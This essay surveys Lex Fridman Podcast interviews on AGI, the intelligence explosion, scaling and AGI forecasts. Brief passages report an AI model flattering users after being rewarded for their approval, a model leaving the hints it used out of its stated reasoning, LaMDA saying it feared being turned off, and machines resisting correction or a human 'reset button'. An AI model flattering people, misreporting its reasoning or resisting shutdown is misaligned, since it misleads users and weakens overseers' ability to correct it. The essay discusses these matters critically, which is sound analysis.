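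LeCun's case for waiting is also weaker than it looks because, an hour into the same interview, he outlined the design he had said was missing. An autonomous system needs a model of the world, an objective, and a module that finds the actions that best serve the objective. Each can go wrong, and he said that a human whose objective was out of line with what one really wants "would be a psychopath". If he could already say where misalignment would arise, others could start working on it. By 2026 developers were running agents that pursue goals over many steps, though not with LeCun's design, and Yoshua Bengio has since described concrete incidents.

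LeCun also disliked the term AGI, because he thought human intelligence was not general at all. He imagined a surgeon cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting its million fibres in random order. The same information would reach the brain, but the child would never learn to see properly, because the visual cortex is wired for signals from neighbouring points to arrive together. He argued that people seem general only because they can't imagine the tasks that are beyond them. He was right, but this has little bearing on the danger, because a machine could outdo people at the tasks they care about without being good at every conceivable task.

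### Chollet against the intelligence explosion

The most alarming scenarios involve an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI capability grows rapidly once AI systems improve AI themselves. François Chollet of Google, who created the widely used programming library Keras, questioned the reasoning behind this idea in his episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast.

Chollet first objected to the scenario's definition of intelligence as a property of a brain on its own, like the height of a building. He thought intelligence came from a brain, a body and an environment together, so improving the brain alone would not make it take off. He also didn't think very clever people were limited by their brains. In his view, Einstein succeeded because he was a genius who met a big problem at the right time, and many people as gifted may have spent their lives as patent clerks. This is a fair point about individuals,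 but it applies less to AI research, where a laboratory would give its system a big problem and the computers to work on it.

Chollet's next premise was that whenever one part of a connected system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. A device that turned its own acceleration into more acceleration would not reach infinite speed, because air resistance would stop it, and without air, something else would.

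Chollet's evidence was science, which he called a superhuman problem-solving system that already improves itself, since it produces computers and the internet, which speed up science. Yet he said its progress is linear while the people and money it uses grow exponentially. He cited work by the physicist Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries from the past century or more, and the ratings stayed roughly flat over time. Chollet attributed this to "exponential friction," meaning that newcomers have more to learn, researchers spend more time keeping up with one another, and the cheap experiments have all been done. He expected a self-improving AI to meet the same friction, though he said this was an argument and not a proof.

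The expert ratings are weak evidence because the importance of a discovery has no natural unit. But suppose Chollet is right that each advance is harder than the last. If an AI that does research becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many copies, whereas human scientists take decades to raise and train. Progress then depends on how fast the workforce grows compared with how fast the problems get harder. In the table, the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, and each doubling doubles the number of AI researchers.

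| Doubling | Months needed if each takes 1.5 times the work of the last | Months needed if each takes 3 times the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 9 | 18 |
| 3rd | 6.8 | 27 |
| 4th | 5.1 | 40.5 |

Both columns have exponential friction, but only one slows down. The faster one would in theory fit infinitely many doublings into four years, so some physical limit would have to stop it, as Chollet says, but that limit could be far beyond human ability. The calculation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the useful work, which is doubtful if they all need the same computers for their experiments.

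Chollet was probably right that bottlenecks move, but that does not mean progress must stay linear. Nobody yet knows which column of the table is closer to the truth. The case for concern does not depend on an intelligence explosion, because a machine that resists correction is a problem however slowly it arrives. A slow arrival would mainly give people more time to notice the problem.

Chollet also told Fridman that for many people an intelligence explosion was a belief system, resembling religious stories of apocalypse and paradise. Russell had made a similar charge against the other side, accusing AI researchers of motivated reasoning. Both may be right about some people, but their remarks don't help decide the question.

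### What deep learning lacked

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of deep learning, expected AGI to come eventually but thought the field was taking the wrong approach. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Gary Marcus*, he said that machines lack common sense, such as the knowledge that people drink because they are thirsty, and that reading is therefore "completely outside the current technology". He argued that deep learning finds correlations but does not apply rules to any value of a variable, as algebra does. In 1998 he had trained small networks to repeat even numbers, and they never managed odd ones because the last binary digit had always been zero in training. He recommended hybrids of deep learning with older, rule-based methods. On safety, he said that nobody can align a system that "traffics only in correlations", because it does not understand what it is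 supposed to value.

Marcus gave the example of a DeepMind researcher who had shown him that GPT-2 could continue "a rose is a rose, a tulip is a tulip, a lily is a". Marcus asked whether it could do the same with invented words, such as "a dax is a dax", and the researcher reported problems. Marcus took this as a sign that a fundamental limit had held for 21 years. Current models do this easily with any invented word. They are still based on the transformer, the design behind GPT-2, which can copy an earlier word even if it did not appear in its training data. So on this example Marcus was wrong to think that the architecture had to change. His prediction that people would build hybrids and call them deep learning was more accurate, since many of today's systems also write and run ordinary code.

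He also set a harder test, in which a machine should be able to watch almost any film and explain why the characters do what they do. Famous films no longer make a fair test, because their plot summaries are in the models' training data.

Brockman had shared some of these doubts. He thought scaling up GPT-2 alone was unlikely to produce full reasoning, because people can think longer to get a better answer, while GPT-2 did a fixed amount of work for each symbol. He suggested that a model could perhaps write out "a whole sequence of thoughts" and keep only the end, a small tweak that he said might or might not be enough. This was among the most accurate technical guesses in these interviews, as OpenAI released a model that worked much like this, o1, in September 2024.

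Melanie Mitchell (#61, December 2019), a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, thought the missing piece in AI was the ability to form concepts and make analogies. She had worked on this since the 1980s with Copycat, a program that solves puzzles such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to?" The usual answer is *ijl*, which requires seeing the change as "replace the last letter with its successor" rather than "replace *c* with *d*". She did not think deep learning alone was giving machines such concepts. She was also sceptical of stories in which a superintelligent machine pursues a goal without any sense of what people want, because she doubted that intelligence could be separated so cleanly from common sense and values.

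Researchers have since tested language models on Mitchell's puzzles. *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2023) found that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of its analogy problems, including letter strings. In 2024, Lewis and Mitchell responded by shuffling the alphabet, so that the successor of *c* might be *q*. People could still solve the problems, but the GPT models did much worse, which suggested that they had relied on familiar sequences. Webb and colleagues then showed that GPT-4 could solve the shuffled versions if it could write and run code to keep track of the order. This suggests the failure was more a matter of bad counting than a missing concept. Mitchell's claim has held up only slightly better than Marcus's example.

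### Bostrom, mostly on simulations

Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) had done much to bring the dangers of AI to public attention, was a guest in March 2020 (#83). He and Fridman spent about the first hour and a half of their nearly two-hour conversation on the simulation argument and related puzzles before turning to those dangers.

The argument is that at least one of three things is true: nearly all civilisations like ours die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, nearly all that could run them choose not to, or we are almost certainly living in one. This is because if many civilisations ran many simulations, simulated people would vastly outnumber everyone else. The topic is somewhat related to AI risk, since the first possibility would mean that something destroys nearly every civilisation at about our stage.

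Bostrom was less gloomy than his reputation suggested when the conversation turned to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. He thought the benefits could be enormous. His book had focused on the dangers because plenty of people would pursue the benefits anyway, while few were studying what might go wrong.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had given a reason for putting safety ahead of speed. If the future could hold a vast number of good lives, a delay loses only a small part of it, while extinction loses everything. By his estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. That figure depends on counting people who do not yet exist as much as those who do. Bostrom acknowledged that speed matters much more for someone who cares mainly about people alive now,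 because many of them will die before a delayed technology could help them.

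## Mid-2020 to November 2022: language models and nearer dates for AGI

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought AGI would take deep learning plus "maybe another small idea", far less than Russell had expected in 2018. Fridman recorded their interview (#94) before the pandemic and published it in May 2020, about three weeks before OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. Sutskever probably knew about the work on GPT-3, but on the podcast he argued from GPT-2 and older systems.

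He expected larger language models to understand more because of the order in which a network learns to predict the next word. It first picks up crude patterns, such as where spaces and capital letters go, and then spelling and grammar. After that, it can improve its predictions only by picking up meaning and facts, which requires a larger network. OpenAI had seen this in a small network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The network did not capture whether a review was favourable when it had 500 units, but when it had 4,000, a single unit tracked this, although doing so was never part of the task.

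In classical statistics, very large networks were considered risky because a model with enough parameters can memorise random quirks in its training data. Sutskever and his colleagues had found that as a network grows, its results improve, then get worse until it is just large enough to fit its training data perfectly, and then improve again. At the worst point, roughly one setting of the parameters fits the data, so a small quirk in the data changes the whole model. A larger network has many settings that fit, and training tends to find a simple one. This explains why a larger network need not perform worse, but it doesn't explain why size should produce understanding.

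### Whether neural networks can reason

When Fridman asked whether neural networks could reason, Sutskever answered "Why not?" He pointed to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program whose network plays Go better than almost anyone even without searching ahead. Fridman objected that Go is a very constrained world, and Sutskever replied that humans can reason too, which shows that some network can reason but not that one trained on text will.

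His remark about training was more useful. He said that a network solves a problem in the easiest way it can, so it won't reason unless the task requires it. He expected networks that did reason to look much like existing ones, perhaps "a little bit more recurrent", feeding more of their own results back into later steps. OpenAI's o1 fits this description well. Its developers kept the transformer design and rewarded the model for solving problems that take several steps. The written-out thoughts that Brockman had guessed at are a kind of recurrence, because the model uses them as input for later steps.

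Sutskever said he would be impressed by really good code and by proofs of hard theorems. He said that if a network proves an unproven theorem, "it's hard to argue you don't reason". The proofs of 2026 meet that standard. He also wanted a system that never makes a mistake a human wouldn't make, and models that misread simple pictures still fail that test.

Language models quickly got better at writing code. Wojciech Zaremba, another OpenAI co-founder, was leading the company's work on language and code generation when he appeared on the podcast (*Wojciech Zaremba*, 2021). He and Fridman discussed GPT-3 and Codex, the model that powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Codex was a GPT model further trained on public code. Zaremba had just co-written *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021), which gave models 164 short programming problems and ran their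 answers against tests. GPT-3 solved none of the problems, while Codex solved 28.8% on the first attempt and 70.2% when allowed 100 attempts.

Codex was less than a tenth the size of GPT-3, so its advantage came from the data rather than scale. Zaremba had drawn a similar lesson from robotics. OpenAI had closed the robotics team he led, and that summer he said a shortage of data had held the team back.

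### People as the board, AGI as the chief executive

Sutskever defended the staged release of GPT-2. He said AI was maturing, and that it was better to think about a system's effects a little too early than a little too late. He wanted competing companies to build trust gradually because "we're all in it together". He later went further, telling The Verge in March 2023 that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly.

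Fridman asked Sutskever what he would do if he had an AGI. Sutskever imagined humanity as the board of a company and the AGI as its chief executive. The people of each city or country would vote on what their AGI should do, and the AGI would carry out their decision. The board could always fire the AGI by pressing a reset button.

Sutskever later voted, as a member of OpenAI's board, to dismiss Altman as chief executive in 2023, and within days he said he regretted it. The board had the legal power to fire Altman, but doing so was hard because the staff and investors depended on him. A country whose hospitals and power grid depended on an AGI would also find it hard to remove, even if the AGI did nothing to resist.

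Sutskever was confident that the reset button could work, because developers could build systems that "will want to be controlled by their humans". He said an AGI could have a deep drive to help humans flourish, like the drive that makes parents glad to feed and dress their children. The comparison undermines his point, because parents who want their children to flourish still don't let a three-year-old decide whether to cross the road. When a machine thinks people are making a mistake, it will act differently if it wants them to flourish than if it wants them to control it.

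He also sketched a method in which developers would train one network to learn human judgements about different situations, then use it to supply the goal for a more capable system that learns by trial and error. OpenAI had already experimented with this, and it later used a version to make ChatGPT. People ranked the model's answers, a second network learned to predict the rankings, and the language model learned to produce answers that the second network scored highly.

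The method made language models far more useful, but it teaches a model to do what the people rating it approve of, which may not be good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, partly a result of the company having started to reward the model for users' thumbs-up ratings.

Sutskever said he would find it "trivial" to give up control of an AGI himself, and that having such power sounded terrifying. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and a month later co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. The plan removes the pressure to sell products before then. It also leaves a small private company, rather than voters in cities and countries, to decide what counts as safe.

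### Chollet's test

François Chollet, who had argued against an intelligence explosion in 2019, returned in August 2020 (#120) to discuss how to measure intelligence. He objected to judging a machine's intelligence by its skill at a task, because developers can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets.

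His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. This simplified puzzle is based on one in the public set:

```
Example, before      Example, after       New grid

# # # . # # #        # # # . # # #        . # # # # .
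# . # . # . .        # o # . # . .        . # . . # .
# # # . # # #        # # # . # # #        . # # # # .

# . . . . .

# # # . . .
```

The rule is to fill any space that a shape completely encloses. In the new grid, that means filling the two cells inside the rectangle and leaving the open shape below unchanged. Most people see this at once. A program that had learned "put an *o* in the middle of a three-by-three square" would fail. Each puzzle has its own rule, so practice on old puzzles should help much less than it does on most tests.

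GPT-3 scored zero on ARC-AGI. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the organisers' spending limit and 87.5% with far more computing power. The organisers released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on it in February 2026. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. When it launched in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%, though much stronger models have come out since.

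These results support both sides of the argument over scaling. For years, building language models larger than GPT-3 improved results little, as Chollet expected. But the systems that eventually made large gains were still language models, with extra training in reasoning and more time to work through each problem.

Chollet has also become more modest about what the first test showed. His 2019 paper suggested that a machine able to solve the puzzles as well as people could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. In January 2025, in a comment Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Chollet called the test the "most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible" and said that passing it shows only that a system has some. Revising a test's meaning once something passes it is reasonable, but each revision makes it less clear what result would count as general intelligence.

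### LeCun's case against learning from text alone

Yann LeCun of Meta, formerly Facebook, shared Sutskever's faith in deep learning but not in text. In his second interview (#258, 22 January 2022), he said a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while a computer can't do it properly after millions of hours of simulated practice, because the teenager already has a model of how the world works. Anyone driving beside a cliff knows what will happen if they turn the wheel the wrong way, but a system that learns only by trial and error has to go over the edge thousands of times to find out. Babies acquire this knowledge mostly by watching, and LeCun thought machines should do the same through self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict hidden parts of its data without human labels.

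Self-supervised learning has the advantage of giving a machine more feedback than trial and error or labeled examples. Trial and error gives it a single number once in a while. A label chosen from 1,000 categories gives it just under 10 bits of information, since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. Predicting a video clip and then seeing what happened gives it vastly more. This also helps explain why language models work. Each word from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries up to about 17 bits, and the internet has an enormous number of words that nobody has to label.

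Video is harder to predict than text because a language model can give every word in its vocabulary a probability, but nobody can list every possible next frame. LeCun wanted machines to predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel. Training a network to do this in the obvious way can lead to collapse, where it gives every clip the same summary, so its predictions are always right but it has learned nothing. Much of his research was about preventing this.

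LeCun thought text could never be enough because it contains too little information about the world. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He believed no text explains this, so even a "GPT 5000" would never learn it.

Within about a year, models trained only on text were answering that question correctly. LeCun was probably right that few writers state the fact, but people often write about trays, trains and things falling off carts, and a model can work out the general pattern from those examples. His broader point has held up better, since no machine learns to drive in 20 hours.

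LeCun still regards language models as a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and started AMI Labs to build world models. His best evidence so far is Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), a system that learned from more than a million hours of video. After training on another 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move unfamiliar objects in laboratories it had no recordings of. This is impressively little robot data, but moving objects around a table is still far from human-level intelligence.

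Sutskever later moved part of the way towards LeCun's view. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, and that models still generalised much worse than people.

### Trusting machines nobody understands

In the first episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Max Tegmark worried about machines whose goals conflict with ours. When he returned in January 2021 (#155), he began with a more immediate problem, people's trust in machines they do not understand. He said automation had so far done harm this way, not by turning evil. Boeing's engineers did not fully understand a simple automated system on the 737 Max, and many people died. The trading firm Knight Capital switched on new software that lost about $10 million a minute for 44 minutes.

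He also described GPT-3 as a powerful system whose workings nobody could explain. His slogan was "intelligible intelligence". Engineers trust a rocket because they know Newton's laws, and he wanted the same understanding of any AI that affects people's lives, with proofs for the most critical systems. His group's program, AI Feynman, trained a neural network on numbers generated by a physics formula and then studied the network to recover the formula. It succeeded with all 100 equations from Richard Feynman's lectures that the group tried.

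That success may not carry over to language models. The program worked because a short formula existed for it to find, but there may be no short description of how to write a good essay.

Besides analysing a network's individual neurons, Sutskever had suggested a much easier method. He thought we could ask a language model what it is thinking, as we do with people. But a model may not report its own reasoning accurately. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases where a model had used one. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time. Tegmark's standard may be unreachable for large models, but asking a model about its reasoning is clearly not enough on its own.

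Fridman had agreed with Pinker in 2018, but he had become more worried too. Introducing Tegmark in 2021, he called researchers' lack of interest in existential risk "dangerous and uninspiring", and compared the situation to a lobster in slowly warming water.

### Hassabis and the LaMDA dispute

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told the Washington Post that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Its replies to him had included a statement that it was afraid of being turned off. Google rejected the claim that LaMDA was sentient and later fired him.

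Fridman's interview with Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's sister company DeepMind, came out on 1 July 2022, less than three weeks after the LaMDA story. Hassabis thought that no existing system was even slightly conscious, and that people tend to see minds in things that lack them. He was surely right that LaMDA's words proved nothing, because a model trained on human writing will produce sentences about fearing death whether or not it feels anything. For the same reason, a model's denials would not prove that it felt nothing.

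Other leading researchers were less sure about whether neural networks in general could be conscious. Sutskever had told Fridman that humans are conscious, so if artificial networks are similar enough to brains, some of them should be conscious too. In February 2022 he wrote on Twitter that the large networks of the time might be "slightly conscious", and LeCun promptly disagreed. They disagree about how similar to a brain a network must be to be conscious, and nobody has a test for that.

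Hassabis wanted AGI mainly as a tool for science. His best example was AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which later won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He thought society more widely, not only the people who built AGI, should help decide how to use it. But Google controlled DeepMind's work when he spoke. DeepMind had tried for years to get a legal structure that would give it more independence, and Google had ended those talks in 2021.

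### Karpathy on transformers

Andrej Karpathy, who had recently left Tesla, appeared in October 2022 (#333), a month before ChatGPT's release. He described the transformer as a trainable general-purpose computer that can express many kinds of computation, is easy to optimise, and runs efficiently on parallel chips. In 2020, Sutskever had given similar reasons for its success and warned against crediting any single one. Karpathy was also struck by how little the design had changed since 2017. If researchers could keep the same design and improve the data and the scale, progress would depend less on new ideas.

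He expected AGI, which he described as automated systems that people can interact with much as they do with one another, on a screen or in the physical world. Years earlier at OpenAI, he had worked on a project to train agents to use a keyboard and mouse. The project came too early, because the agents began by pressing keys at random. He thought developers could now start from a language model whose training had already covered what a web page was for. Companies built their computer-using agents this way over the next few years.

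Karpathy took the dangers seriously, including the more ordinary danger of bots passing for people online. He thought people might need a way to prove they were human. He expected many more users to react as Lemoine had to LaMDA, because the models would keep getting better at conversation.

### Dates for AGI, then and now

Two guests in the second half of 2022 offered dates. Ray Kurzweil (#321, September 2022) repeated his prediction, first published in 1999, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge talks by text to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil has in mind a demanding version, set out in a $20,000 bet he made with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor in 2002, in which each judge questions each contestant for two hours. In a 2025 experiment by Jones and Bergen, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, but their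 conversations lasted only five minutes.

The programmer John Carmack, known for the games *Doom* and *Quake*, appeared on the podcast in August 2022. He expected the code for an AGI to run to tens of thousands of lines, not millions, and thought fewer than half a dozen key ideas were missing. Carmack has named 2030 as a goal for the first clear signs of AGI, which would still be well short of a finished product. Russell had counted about as many missing ideas in 2018 but expected them to take more than 40 years, so the number of missing ideas is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive.

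LeCun gave no year. He had no doubt that machines would surpass people in every domain, but said it would take a long time. He said some people at DeepMind who had once thought it would be easier now agreed.

The table lists these answers beside two forecasts from 2026. They come from a panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) and from the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

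| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | January 2022 | Machines surpass people in every domain | No year; "a long time" |
| Carmack | 2022 and later | First clear signs of AGI | About 2030 |
| Kurzweil | September 2022 | A computer passes a long Turing test | 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median) |
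| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 (median) |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely 2027 |

Kurzweil's milestone is probably the easiest in the table, since a machine could converse convincingly for two hours and still do accounting badly. His date therefore doesn't conflict with the panel's much later one. The panel's medians are also conditional on the milestone arriving this century, so they exclude the possibility that it takes longer or never happens.

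The two 2026 forecasts are much harder to reconcile. The AI Futures Project also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. An AI that could do that would meet the panel's standard, or come very close, about twenty years before the panel's median dates. Different definitions can't explain a gap that large. Timing may explain a little of it, because the panel answered in the spring, before the mathematical results of the autumn. But the November update relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so its forecast depends heavily on whether that continues. Chollet raised this question in 2019, when he argued that fixing one bottleneck exposes the next.
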